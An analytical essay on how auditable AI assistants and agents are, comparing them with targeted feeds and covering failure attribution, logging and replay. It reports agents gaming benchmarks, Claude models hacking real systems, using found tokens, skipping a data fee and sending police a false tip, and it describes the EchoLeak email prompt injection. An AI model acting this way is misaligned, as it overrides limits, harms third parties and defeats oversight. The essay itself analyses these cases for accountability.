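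Expert readers can do better if they already know the problem well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a project in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help and wrote up their results. The papers' original authors judged both write-ups and rejected them, but they had already spent months on the same problems, which few users of an agent will have done. One recurring fault was instruction drift, a gradual departure from what the agent was told to do. Because it is gradual, a reader can see it only over many steps.

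A score shows even less of a run than a report does. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues carried out 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), then used a language model to help inspect the logs. Some agents had searched for the benchmark itself on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data, instead of solving the task. Others had misused credit cards in tasks about booking flights. A table of scores can't show whether an agent solved a problem or looked up the answer, and an agent that looked it up may even rank higher.

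Training can also affect what an agent writes for its readers. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even when nobody had mentioned one. It was also adding excessive caveats to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training to remove these habits. In some training runs, Anthropic had also accidentally rewarded or penalized the model's private reasoning. It tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would deprive investigators of the kind of evidence Epoch relied on.

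### Locating the step that went wrong

When Grace's members arrive at a hall they can't enter, someone will want to know what went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. For a failed run with steps 1 to n:

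t* = min {t : the run succeeds if step t is corrected}

In Grace's case t* is probably 4. If the note had recorded that the lift was broken, the agent would have picked another hall. Telling the second agent about the wheelchairs at step 6 might also have saved the event, but that step came later. t* could arguably be 1, since a better plan would have included a call to the hall. The answer depends on what counts as a mistake and on chance, because an agent that resumes from a corrected step may fail for another reason. To determine t* rigorously, an investigator would have to rerun the task many times from each candidate step and compare the success rates.

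Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the decisive error just by reading failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2 per cent. In *TRAIL*, a second benchmark from 2025, Deshpande and colleagues had models find and classify the errors that people had marked in 148 logs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent. Developers have replaced all these models several times, and current ones are much better at long and difficult tasks, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the best models of December 2026 would do.

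Anthropic's searches of its own logs provide more recent evidence about the easier problem of finding runs in which something serious happened. In July 2026 the company announced that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests of their hacking skills. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched roughly 141,000 transcripts to find these cases.

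The first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across them in August, about seven months later, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation group. The incident had gone undetected because the search didn't cover those transcripts, not because a reader misunderstood them.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, a person would need about 77 years of full-time work to read them. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is encouraging, but four is a small number of cases. A method that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch all four one time in sixteen. The search was also limited to a particular kind of event.

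### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In a test in the summer of 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia Police Department site where the public can send information about unsolved murders. It filled in the form for a real case and submitted it.

The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," a line that ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) also quotes. It claimed to recall someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging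 in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

The tip was readable, and a detective might have noticed the missing contact details. But nothing in the text showed that a machine had written it or that it was part of a test. A reader needed the earlier steps of the run to learn this, and only Anthropic had them. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

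Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, but Anthropic's own account gives 8 October, when its technical review was complete. The run had gone unnoticed for 72 days, and another nine or ten passed before the police heard about it. The department called the delay "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) also reports criticism of the time Anthropic took to come forward. Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip, so a rule requiring companies to report known incidents quickly would have shortened it by only about a week.

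Anthropic's 31 August account of its earlier incidents shows why detection was slow. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The later searches were much broader but had other targets. In August the company scanned recent tests of unreleased models for escapes from their closed test environments. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and its test involved live websites from the start, so there was no escape to find. The search of 481 million transcripts was for incidents at least as serious as unauthorized access to a computer system. Either the Philadelphia run was not among them, or the search missed it.

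Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, disclosed the tip along with other cases, some of which involved websites run by US government agencies. Bot Mutiny summarizes several of them:

- Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool hosted by a university for a scientific analysis and couldn't reach it. It found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there.
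- Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens, which work like passwords, in the settings of a local government's property map, and used them to query the server behind the map.
- While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, Mythos 5 obtained data from a state agency's database without paying the fee.

The last of these shows the difficulty most clearly, because a table of correct statistics looks the same whether or not Claude paid for the data. The researcher could judge the result by reading the table, but would have had to read the steps to learn how Claude produced it.

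Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the four hacking incidents. It describes most of them as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In the case of the tip, it thinks Claude was probably producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. That reading is plausible given the task, though Anthropic warns that it may change. Anthropic has built software that blocked all the described actions in tests, and has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring.

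Anthropic also chose to publish these cases, which makes it look worse than a company that had never searched its logs. The police had the tip in their records but didn't know what it was, so they could not have uncovered what happened themselves. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

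### Do agents leave better records than chats and feeds?

The same events can also be read as good news for legibility. An agent needs a record of its work to continue, so its software routinely saves the tool calls, results and notes. Ten weeks after the tip, Anthropic could recover Claude's exact words and instructions, and could see that the web page contained no description of a suspect. Someone who wants to know why a feed showed them an angry post ten weeks ago has no comparable record, and a chat without an agent usually leaves only the questions and answers.

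A good record also allows experiments. Anthropic wanted to find out whether Claude had attacked real systems only because it believed they were simulated. It edited the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and let Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the mistaken belief did not fully explain the behavior. Anthropic published the transcript so that outsiders could build on its analysis.

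This is a strong argument that agents can be more auditable than feeds, and in some respects than chats. But it depends on the record being as complete as it looks. Epoch's best evidence came from the models' reasoning, which some providers show to customers only in summary, and in Grace's case an investigator would need the summary written at step 5 as well as the web page from step 3. The argument also assumes that someone has a reason to check the record. Epoch's researchers checked two suspicious write-ups closely because that was the purpose of their project, whereas Anthropic had hundreds of millions of transcripts and no complaint it could use to narrow the search.

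For premise 1, the more serious problem is who holds the record. Allan Brooks could download his whole conversation and give it to a newspaper. Grace might be able to open her agent's log, though she would probably need help to search it. The Philadelphia police were not using Claude, and they couldn't ask for the log of a run they didn't know had taken place.

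## Whether assistants are becoming as opaque as recommender feeds

A targeted advertisement is invisible to everyone outside its audience. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues argue in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (2021) that this isolation defeats the usual ways of policing advertisements. If their argument also applies to chatbots, readable answers may do less to get faults corrected than one would expect.

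### Why targeted advertisements escape complaint

Milano and colleagues define a personal context as the facts about a person together with the content that person sees. Epistemic fragmentation occurs when people cannot see one another's personal contexts. Readers of a printed newspaper are not fragmented, because each knows that the others see the same advertisements. A filter bubble, by contrast, limits the variety of what one person sees. Someone could see a wide range of advertisements online and still not know what their neighbour sees.

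This matters because regulators have relied on complaints, mostly from third parties. A financial adviser reports an advertisement for a fraudulent tax scheme that would never have fooled her. A teacher reports a fashion advertisement that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. If the scheme's promoters can show the advertisement only to people in financial trouble, the adviser never sees it.

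One response is to make users more aware by explaining why they see an advertisement and giving them control over their data. Milano and colleagues think this fails because isolated users lack the information that would reveal the harm. A woman can't notice that she never gets advertisements for well-paid jobs. A man who gets a car advertisement built on a sexist stereotype may agree with the stereotype and have no complaint. Constant vigilance would also cancel out the convenience targeting is supposed to bring.

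Regulators and platforms can also look for harmful advertisements themselves. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority has used avatars posing as children to find out which advertisements a child would see. But a monitor has to decide in advance what counts as harmful and which groups to watch, and ideas about both change. To find out who isn't being shown job advertisements, the monitor would need a representative sample of everything the platform shows, sorted by audience. Collecting that is expensive and raises privacy problems.

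Milano and colleagues propose a civic model instead, in which ordinary people and organisations can see parts of one another's personal contexts and can also see what the monitor is doing. They suggest four ways of moving towards it, and don't think any of them would be enough alone:

- Regulators could require broad targeting categories, or some random noise, so that people outside the target group also see an advertisement.
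- They could limit the proportion of advertisements that are targeted.
- They could ban targeting.
- Technology could rebuild a public forum. Researchers might pay a representative sample of people to use a browser that records what they see, or companies might publish statistics on how outcomes differ between groups.

Showing a small share of advertisements to random people could be enough to reach experts. Suppose the tax scheme's promoters buy 100,000 views, and the rules require 2 per cent of them to go to people chosen at random. If one adult in 500 is a financial adviser, about four advisers will see the advertisement.

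### Testing the argument on assistants

The argument depends on four claims: people see different content without knowing how it differs, outsiders are often the best judges of a harm, awareness does not help an isolated person, and central monitoring cannot replace the missing complaints.

Chatbots also treat users differently in ways that are hidden, but the differences are narrower. Many people still get nearly the same answer to the same question, and anyone can ask it. A debt adviser can't call up an advertisement aimed at people in debt, but she can ask ChatGPT what someone who owes £8,000 on credit cards should do, and complain if the answer is bad. Her test misses a bad answer only when that answer depends on something stored about the debtor.

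Outsiders matter at least as much for chatbots as for advertisements, but they are less likely to be present, because a chatbot conversation has no audience unless the user shares it. Milano and Prunkl's *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* extends the idea of fragmentation to profiling in general and explains why isolation does harm even before anyone complains. Their example is Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before the term existed. She could make sense of her experience only after speaking to Lin Farley at Cornell University, who had been discussing similar experiences with her students. Those discussions led to the term. ChatGPT's users could also compare experiences in April 2025, because its flattery reached all of them at once.

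Awareness helps somewhat more with chatbots. Milano and Prunkl list three obstacles to understanding a profile: people may not know it exists, may be unable to access it, or may be unable to interpret it. ChatGPT's memory summary reduces the last two. But most ChatGPT users in the 2025 field study had not known about its memory, and a summary of one's own profile doesn't show how the chatbot treats other people.

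The case against central monitoring has weakened since 2021, when Milano and colleagues wrote that machines could not yet replace human judgement in reviewing content. Claude has since reviewed 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for security incidents. The volume of conversations is therefore less of an obstacle, at least for a developer that holds them. But someone still has to decide what counts as harm, and a model that reads conversations one at a time can't detect that men and women get different suggestions about where to live.

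Some of the proposed remedies don't suit chatbots. An irrelevant advertisement does little harm to the person who sees it, but deliberately giving some people medical advice meant for others could injure them. Statistics on how answers differ between groups would suit chatbots better, because collecting them doesn't require giving anybody a worse answer.

### What assistants now share with feeds

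Like a feed, ChatGPT builds its picture of a user partly by guessing. Caswell points out in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that a user can spot and delete a wrong fact in seconds, while a wrong assumption is harder to see and can shape every later answer. ChatGPT can also draw on a growing amount of material. According to OpenAI, even free users in the United States have been able to connect their financial accounts since October 2026.

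Companies have commercial reasons to personalize chatbots further. Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, draws on experience in Meta's AI policy team and nearly a decade of research on targeting. She argues that language models are fairly interchangeable, so users may leave when a competitor releases a better one. A chatbot that has learned someone's habits is harder to replace. This gives companies funded by subscriptions, not just those funded by advertising, a reason to personalize.

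OpenAI's plans fit this account. In WAN-IFRA's *OpenAI's 2026* (2026), OpenAI representative Shetty calls more personalization "a very big opportunity". In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo describes OpenAI's aim as a "personal super-assistant" that remembers context and acts proactively. When OpenAI made the default ChatGPT more personal in May, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted that the changes could increase people's reliance on it. But many people want a chatbot that remembers them, so pursuing personalization is not in itself evidence of bad intentions.

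#### Advertising in ChatGPT

Assistants most resemble feeds in their advertising. OpenAI was piloting advertisements in ChatGPT by March 2026, and announced in May, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, that the pilot would expand to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. The advertisements appear on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. In an example from Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, someone who asks for help choosing a mattress may see a mattress advertisement next to the answer.

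According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes", which sounds much like how feeds rank posts by predicted responses. It considers the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about where the product might be relevant. If the user has turned on personalized ads, it can also use past chats and memory. OpenAI did not initially offer that option in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

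Users have some control over the advertisements they see in ChatGPT. They can ask why they are seeing a particular advertisement, and Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* describes a page where they can delete their saved interests. According to OpenAI, advertisers learn only the total numbers of views and clicks, never what anyone said. This protects privacy, but it also makes harmful placements harder for outsiders to notice. If someone tells ChatGPT about their gambling debts and an advertisement for expensive loans appears under the reply, the lender doesn't know it appeared there, and no third party is there to object. Milano and colleagues call this an exploitative context, in which the harm comes from where the advertisement is placed rather than from the advertisement itself.

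Switching off personalized advertisements may also achieve less than users expect. OpenAI then chooses advertisements using only the current chat, but memory may already have shaped that chat. If ChatGPT remembers that a user likes cycling and suggests a bike ride, an advertisement for bicycles could follow. Milano and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their own proposed ban, which would not end fragmentation if the content around the advertisements was still targeted. OpenAI says that advertisements do not change ChatGPT's answers, which would mean that answers can influence advertisements but not the reverse.

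### What still separates them

A chatbot's user usually asks for something specific, which gives them a standard for judging the reply. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle can at least tell whether the reply is about that. A feed doesn't answer a request, so its choice of posts can't be wrong in the same way. This difference is starting to shrink slightly. In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its programming tool, that predicts the user's next message. The user can press Tab to accept the prediction, then edit and send it.

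#### Profiles made of text and profiles made of numbers

Profiles also take different forms. A common kind of recommender represents each user as a list of numbers, u, and each post as another list, v. It predicts the user's interest by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

Suppose Priya's numbers are (0.8, −0.3) and those of a post about football are (0.5, 0.9). Her predicted interest is 0.8 × 0.5 + (−0.3) × 0.9 = 0.13, which is only slight. Real lists are much longer, and nobody has decided what each number stands for. The software could rotate every user's list and every post's list by the same angle without changing any prediction. After a turn of 90 degrees, Priya's numbers would be (0.3, 0.8) and the post's (−0.9, 0.5), and the prediction would still be 0.13. Priya can't correct her profile by changing the first number, because it has no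 fixed meaning.

ChatGPT's memory might instead contain the sentence "Priya follows Leeds United". If she lost interest years ago, she can read the sentence and correct it. This is a large advantage over feeds, although feed companies also attach readable labels to people. Milano and colleagues cite a Guardian report that Facebook had labelled some children as interested in gambling and alcohol.

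Readable text is also useful only if the user sees all of it and can trust the controls. Bogen's team found that some systems said they had deleted a memory, then revealed under further questioning that they had only suppressed it. One of her readers could not reproduce this with ChatGPT. She also quotes an instruction in Grok's system prompt never to confirm that it has changed or forgotten a memory.

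#### Versions without personalization

Feeds in Europe have an equivalent to ChatGPT's unpersonalized temporary chats, so those chats are not clearly an advantage for assistants there. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Platforms have a legal duty to provide this option, whereas a company can usually withdraw a product feature when it likes.

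Turning off personalization is more useful for finding faults in a chatbot than in a feed. A user can ask ChatGPT the same question with and without personalization and compare the answers. Switching a feed to newest-first removes the profiling but also changes the ranking rule, so the user can't tell which change made the difference.

### A morning briefing nobody asked for

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (September 2025) announced a product that did research overnight and presented the results the next morning as a set of cards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* lists the inputs Pulse used to choose topics: memories, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct requests, connected apps, and news and trends. Apart from the direct requests, this is how a feed works. Unlike a feed, the briefing ended each day, because OpenAI meant it "not to keep you scrolling".

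Suppose a father asked ChatGPT about his daughter's car seat, and the manufacturer later recalled it. If Pulse left out the recall, he would not know there was anything to complain about. A friend could not reproduce the omission by asking the same question, because the briefing was not a response to a question. Pulse's cards also disappeared after a day unless the user saved or replied to them, so a briefing that someone found suspicious might be gone by the time they looked for it.

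OpenAI withdrew Pulse in mid-2026 and moved daily briefings to scheduled tasks, which users set up themselves. It said it had learned that proactive features work best when they are personalized, lead to action and let the user steer them. The change also makes briefings more legible, because other people can try the user's written instruction. According to OpenAI, users have been able to share a task since August for someone else to run as an independent copy. Two friends could compare the briefings they get from the same instruction, though the assistant's saved memories about each of them would still differ.

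Unrequested output returned in another form in September 2026, when OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations and can text their users. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dated 2 December, extends them to Plus subscribers worldwide and promises that they will find ways to help "before you ask". In one example, a dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and offers to request a refund. The user can check that message in a minute but can't tell which other refunds the dot missed.

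OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. These controls limit the harm a dot can do by acting, but they are of little use when it omits something. A proactive assistant is about as opaque as a feed in what it leaves out.

### A shopping agent that shows one product

Suppose Omar asks an agent to buy a good kettle for under £50. The agent looks at 40 and offers him one for £45. He can judge from the description whether he would be happy with it, but not whether it was the best choice. The agent may have passed over an equally good kettle for £32 because its memory recorded that he once bought an expensive toaster. Even a feed full of advertisements would probably have shown him several kettles.

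Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, warn that an agent's owner could favour its own products, or those of sellers who buy advertisements or share their revenue. People who rely on the agent would have fewer chances to check for themselves. The warning is a prediction based mainly on how existing platforms have behaved, not a finding about current shopping agents. Kapoor and colleagues recommend agents that answer only to the user and run on the user's own hardware or in a private cloud.

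The product in this scenario now exists. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that Plus users in the United States can complete purchases inside ChatGPT, as long as they approve them. Approval lets Omar block a purchase he doesn't want, but it doesn't protect him against a biased choice, because he has seen only one kettle.

Small biases would be hard for any buyer to notice. If an agent made ten million purchases and chose a product that was £3 too expensive in a fifth of them, its users would lose £6 million in total, but none of them would lose enough to investigate.

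This case is easier to fix than the briefing, because other people can repeat Omar's request. A consumer organisation could ask for the same kettle from many accounts and compare the results with the market. The agent could also show a shortlist with its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Omar would still have to trust the shortlist, but he could check a few of the rejected kettles himself.

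### An assistant with weights tuned to one user

A developer could also personalize the model itself. Storing a full copy for every user would be expensive, but low-rank adaptation needs far less space. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers in the model, the method leaves the table unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin tables of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. The developer then stores 65,536 numbers per user for that table instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4 per cent as many.

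Such an assistant would lose the main advantage of a text profile. Priya's old enthusiasm for Leeds United would be spread across thousands of numbers, leaving no sentence for her to correct or copy into a complaint. To remove it, the developer might have to redo the tuning without the conversations in which she mentioned football. The developer could still switch off all of her tuning and ask the same question again, which would show whether the tuning had caused a fault, but not which conversation was responsible.

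It is unclear whether any consumer product worked this way in 2026. None of the four personalization methods in Bogen's essay requires separate weights for each user. OpenAI likewise describes ChatGPT's memory as drawing on chats, instructions, files and connected apps. With users' permission, OpenAI may also train ChatGPT on their conversations, but this changes the model everyone shares. ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to use separate weights for each user, though a smaller company could do so without attracting much attention.

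### A judgement on each part of legibility

Assistants remain much more readable than feeds when they answer a question. A person can check advice about a kettle or a medicine against other sources, whereas a feed's faults lie mostly in what it selects. When an assistant also selects, as a dot or a shopping agent does, its messages are still readable but may leave out its most important decisions.

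*Comparability* has declined the most. It is still good for common questions, and users can test the effect of personalization in a way that feeds don't allow. It is poor for advice that depends on a long memory. For unrequested messages it is about as bad as in a feed, because two people have no shared question to start from.

Assistants are only slightly more shareable than feeds. People can share a post from a feed, but not the reasons it appeared. A chatbot's user can copy the question, the answer and any sources the product lists, which is more informative but reveals more about the user.

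A developer can audit an assistant more easily than a feed, by removing one line of memory and running the question again, but outsiders may be worse off. Leerssen (2023), in *Seeing What Others Are Seeing*, observes that only the platforms hold all the data needed to understand their recommender systems. Still, many of the posts in a feed are public and the major platforms keep archives of advertisements, while chatbot conversations are private. Bogen recalls that in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers studying its advertisements, citing users' privacy. She expects research on chatbots to be harder still because people treat them as confidants.

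## Logging: the record needed to reconstruct an answer or a run

To find out why ChatGPT told Marta, in Manchester, to plant her tomatoes in October, OpenAI would need to have kept the text the model received before answering. Someone therefore has to decide what to log before anything goes wrong. A good log should let another person find out why the model gave an answer or took an action.

### The minimum record

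This test suggests a rule: an item belongs in the record if two causes that need different fixes would look the same without it. A false memory of Melbourne and a gap in the model's knowledge of gardening could both produce "late October". For a chat answer, the rule gives a short list:

- The exact versions of the model and the system prompt, which show whether an update could have caused the fault.
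- The memory text that the software inserted, word for word.
- Passages from web pages and files, with the search queries that found them.
- The earlier turns as the model received them, including any cuts or summaries.
- Settings such as temperature, personalization, location and predicted age.
- The reply, its time, and any reasoning the model wrote first.

A copy of the user's whole memory can't replace the inserted text. In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents with five different memory systems help 50 simulated users, then tried to reconstruct 31 hidden facts about each user from what the agents had stored. The reconstructions scored about 0.6 out of 1 when they used everything in the store, and lower when they used only the five items that the system's own search returned.

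An agent run needs a longer record because the agent also changes things and passes information on. The record also needs to include tool calls and their results, changes to files, approvals, delegated tasks and anything the agent writes to memory.

The table shows a possible record for Grace's agent, which booked a hall with a broken lift for a club with members in wheelchairs. The entry types come from *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a proposed common format for agent logs. Its February version has no separate type for memory or context summaries, so the table lists them as system events.

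| | Type of entry | Content | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System event | Model and system-prompt versions; permission to book halls under £400 without asking | Grace did not have to approve the booking |
| 2 | System event | Memory inserted: "Grace is secretary of a gardening club" | Memory did not cause the fault |
| 3 | Message | Grace's request, including step-free access | The requirement was clear |
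| 4 | Reasoning | "Consider only halls with online booking" | Why the agent ruled out other halls |
| 5 | Tool call and result | Mill Hall's page as the agent received it: £350, lift out of order until April | The warning reached the agent |
| 6 | Tool call | Note: "Mill Hall, £350, has lift" | Where the warning disappeared |
| 7 | System event | Context summary: "Three halls meet all requirements. Mill Hall is cheapest" | What the agent could still read |
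| 8 | Tool call | Delegated task: reserve Mill Hall for 60 people on 14 March | The second agent knew nothing about the wheelchairs |
| 9 | Tool call and result | Booking form with the access box blank; confirmation | What the second agent did |
| 10 | Message | Final report to Grace | What Grace had to go on |
| 11 | Tool call | Memory for later: "Mill Hall suits the gardening club" | The mistake could affect the next booking |

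Entries 5 and 6 show where the fault occurred. Without the saved page in entry 5, an investigator might blame the website. Entry 11 shows that correcting this booking isn't enough, because the agent may choose Mill Hall again next year.

Keeping such a record takes little storage and adds little delay, but it poses serious risks to privacy. The half-million-token log described earlier comes to about 2 megabytes of text, at four characters a token. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) measured a recording delay of 23 microseconds for each model call or tool call, which is 0.008 per cent of the 300 milliseconds they assume a model call takes.

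### What a replay can and cannot reproduce

In the simplest kind of replay, the software runs the agent's program again but supplies every model reply and tool result from the log, so it never contacts the model or the web. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out the conditions for a faithful replay. The task, code and configuration must be the same, and the program must always behave the same way given the recorded inputs. The log must contain every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. Before returning a stored result, the software must check that the new request matches the recorded one.

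Chawla and Koul replayed six recorded failures this way, and the results were identical in all 20 repetitions. Their benchmark simulated the model calls, so it tested the replay software, not a commercial model. For Grace, a replay would show each step exactly as it happened, but it could not show whether a better note at entry 6 would have saved the event.

To find that out, an investigator has to correct the note and let the model continue from there. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for agents that offers this kind of replay, but marks the feature as experimental. Replay faces three main obstacles.

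A live model may, by chance, choose differently even if nothing has changed. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reports that recording the random seed, the number that starts the sampling process, does not guarantee the same output from a remote service. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports exact repetition from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, but commercial services process many people's requests together. An exact match also becomes less likely as a run gets longer. If each of 30 steps independently had a 95 per cent chance of matching the original, the whole run would have only a 21 per cent chance of matching (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

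However, the investigator doesn't need a rerun to reproduce the original wording exactly. If the agent books Mill Hall in 18 of 20 reruns with the original note but in only 1 of 20 with the corrected one, that is strong evidence that the note caused the booking.

*Retired models.* These reruns need the model that made the mistake. The version number in the log identifies that model but doesn't make it available. *NovaFabric* treats running a prompt again a month later as "a new experiment". In the audit of delusional conversations, for example, a GPT-5 endpoint behaved very differently in August and October 2025. A developer could keep old versions and run them for investigators, but an outsider can't do this if the weights are secret.

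*A changed web.* The log can supply Mill Hall's page as it was during the original run. But with the corrected note, the agent may look up a fourth hall, whose page isn't in the log because the agent never visited it in that run. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends deciding in advance how to handle such requests. The investigator could stop the run there or fetch today's page, which may list different prices and free dates.

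Even a perfect rerun can only show how the model's behaviour depends on what it received. For example, it can show that the agent books the wrong hall when the note leaves out the repair, but not why the model left it out. The model's recorded reasoning may help, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Why asking the assistant is no substitute

Asking the assistant why it did something would be much easier than reconstructing the reason from a record. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested how far one can trust an AI companion's description of itself by comparing it with the companion's records. They built Lita, a companion that starts conversations as well as answering, and nine of their colleagues used it on Slack for about a month. Lita had three kinds of long-term memory: facts about each user, observations about the user's habits,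 and notes about how Lita itself was changing.

Afterwards, the researchers used another model to condense Lita's notes about itself into seven statements, which the users rated. They also asked the users about Lita's memory, then checked the software and its logs to see what had happened.

The memory for facts worked. Lita still had all 253 facts it had saved, and users rated its recall of past conversations above the midpoint of the scale. The other two memories had never worked as designed. The software was supposed to increase the confidence assigned to an observation when a new one repeated it. It checked for repeats by looking for at least three shared words, splitting the text into words at spaces. Japanese doesn't normally put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and never found a match.

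As a result, every observation kept its starting confidence of 0.3. When the store was full, the software should have discarded the entries with the lowest confidence, but it discarded the oldest instead. It lost 296 of its 402 observations about users. It kept only 12 of 61 observations about the person who talked to Lita most, and 10 of 15 about the person who talked least. Yet users rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale, and the researchers didn't discover the defect until months after the trial.

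Users were more sceptical that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations, and only one of the nine agreed. Ikeda and Ishikawa argue that people can check a companion's claims when the evidence is in its behaviour or in their own experience, but not when it is in the software. A survey of nine of the researchers' colleagues can't show how common such mistakes are, and because it was anonymous, the researchers could not compare each person's ratings with their logs. The defect itself is certain, however, because it is in the code.

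Lita wrote its replies from a prompt that included some of its stored notes. A note about having grown could lead it to say that it had grown, even if the software had never combined its notes as intended. Users could ask for a list of what Lita remembered, but the list didn't show what it had discarded. An investigator therefore needs a history of additions, merges and deletions as well as the current contents. That history would also help establish when "Melbourne" entered Marta's memory and from which conversation.

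### A framework for investigating agent incidents

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the causes an investigator might find and work back to the records needed to tell them apart. They group the causes under three headings:

- *System factors* include training, the system prompt and the software around the model. In Grace's case, the software replaced the hall's page with a summary.
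- *Contextual factors* include the task, the tools and the information available. The hall's website mentioned the lift and its repair, but the booking form did not require an answer about access.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The agent wrote down the lift and left out the repair. Ezell and colleagues use the term to describe behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

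One case with a missing record is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but the public notices didn't explain why Copilot had followed the instructions. It may have misidentified them as the user's own, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two explanations require different fixes, and an outsider can't tell which is right without the logs and the model's reasoning.

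Under the framework, a developer's incident report should include the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log. The developer should keep the full log, a history of changes to the system and details such as the contents of a shopping basket before and after the agent used it. In serious cases, investigators could also work with the model itself, either at the company or through a special connection.

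Practice is still far behind this proposal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis in AI safety "nascent".

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act has three articles on logs, which apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Birkholz and colleagues, Article 19 requires the companies that provide the systems to keep the logs for at least six months. According to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

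None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education among the Annex III uses and gives their original date as 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

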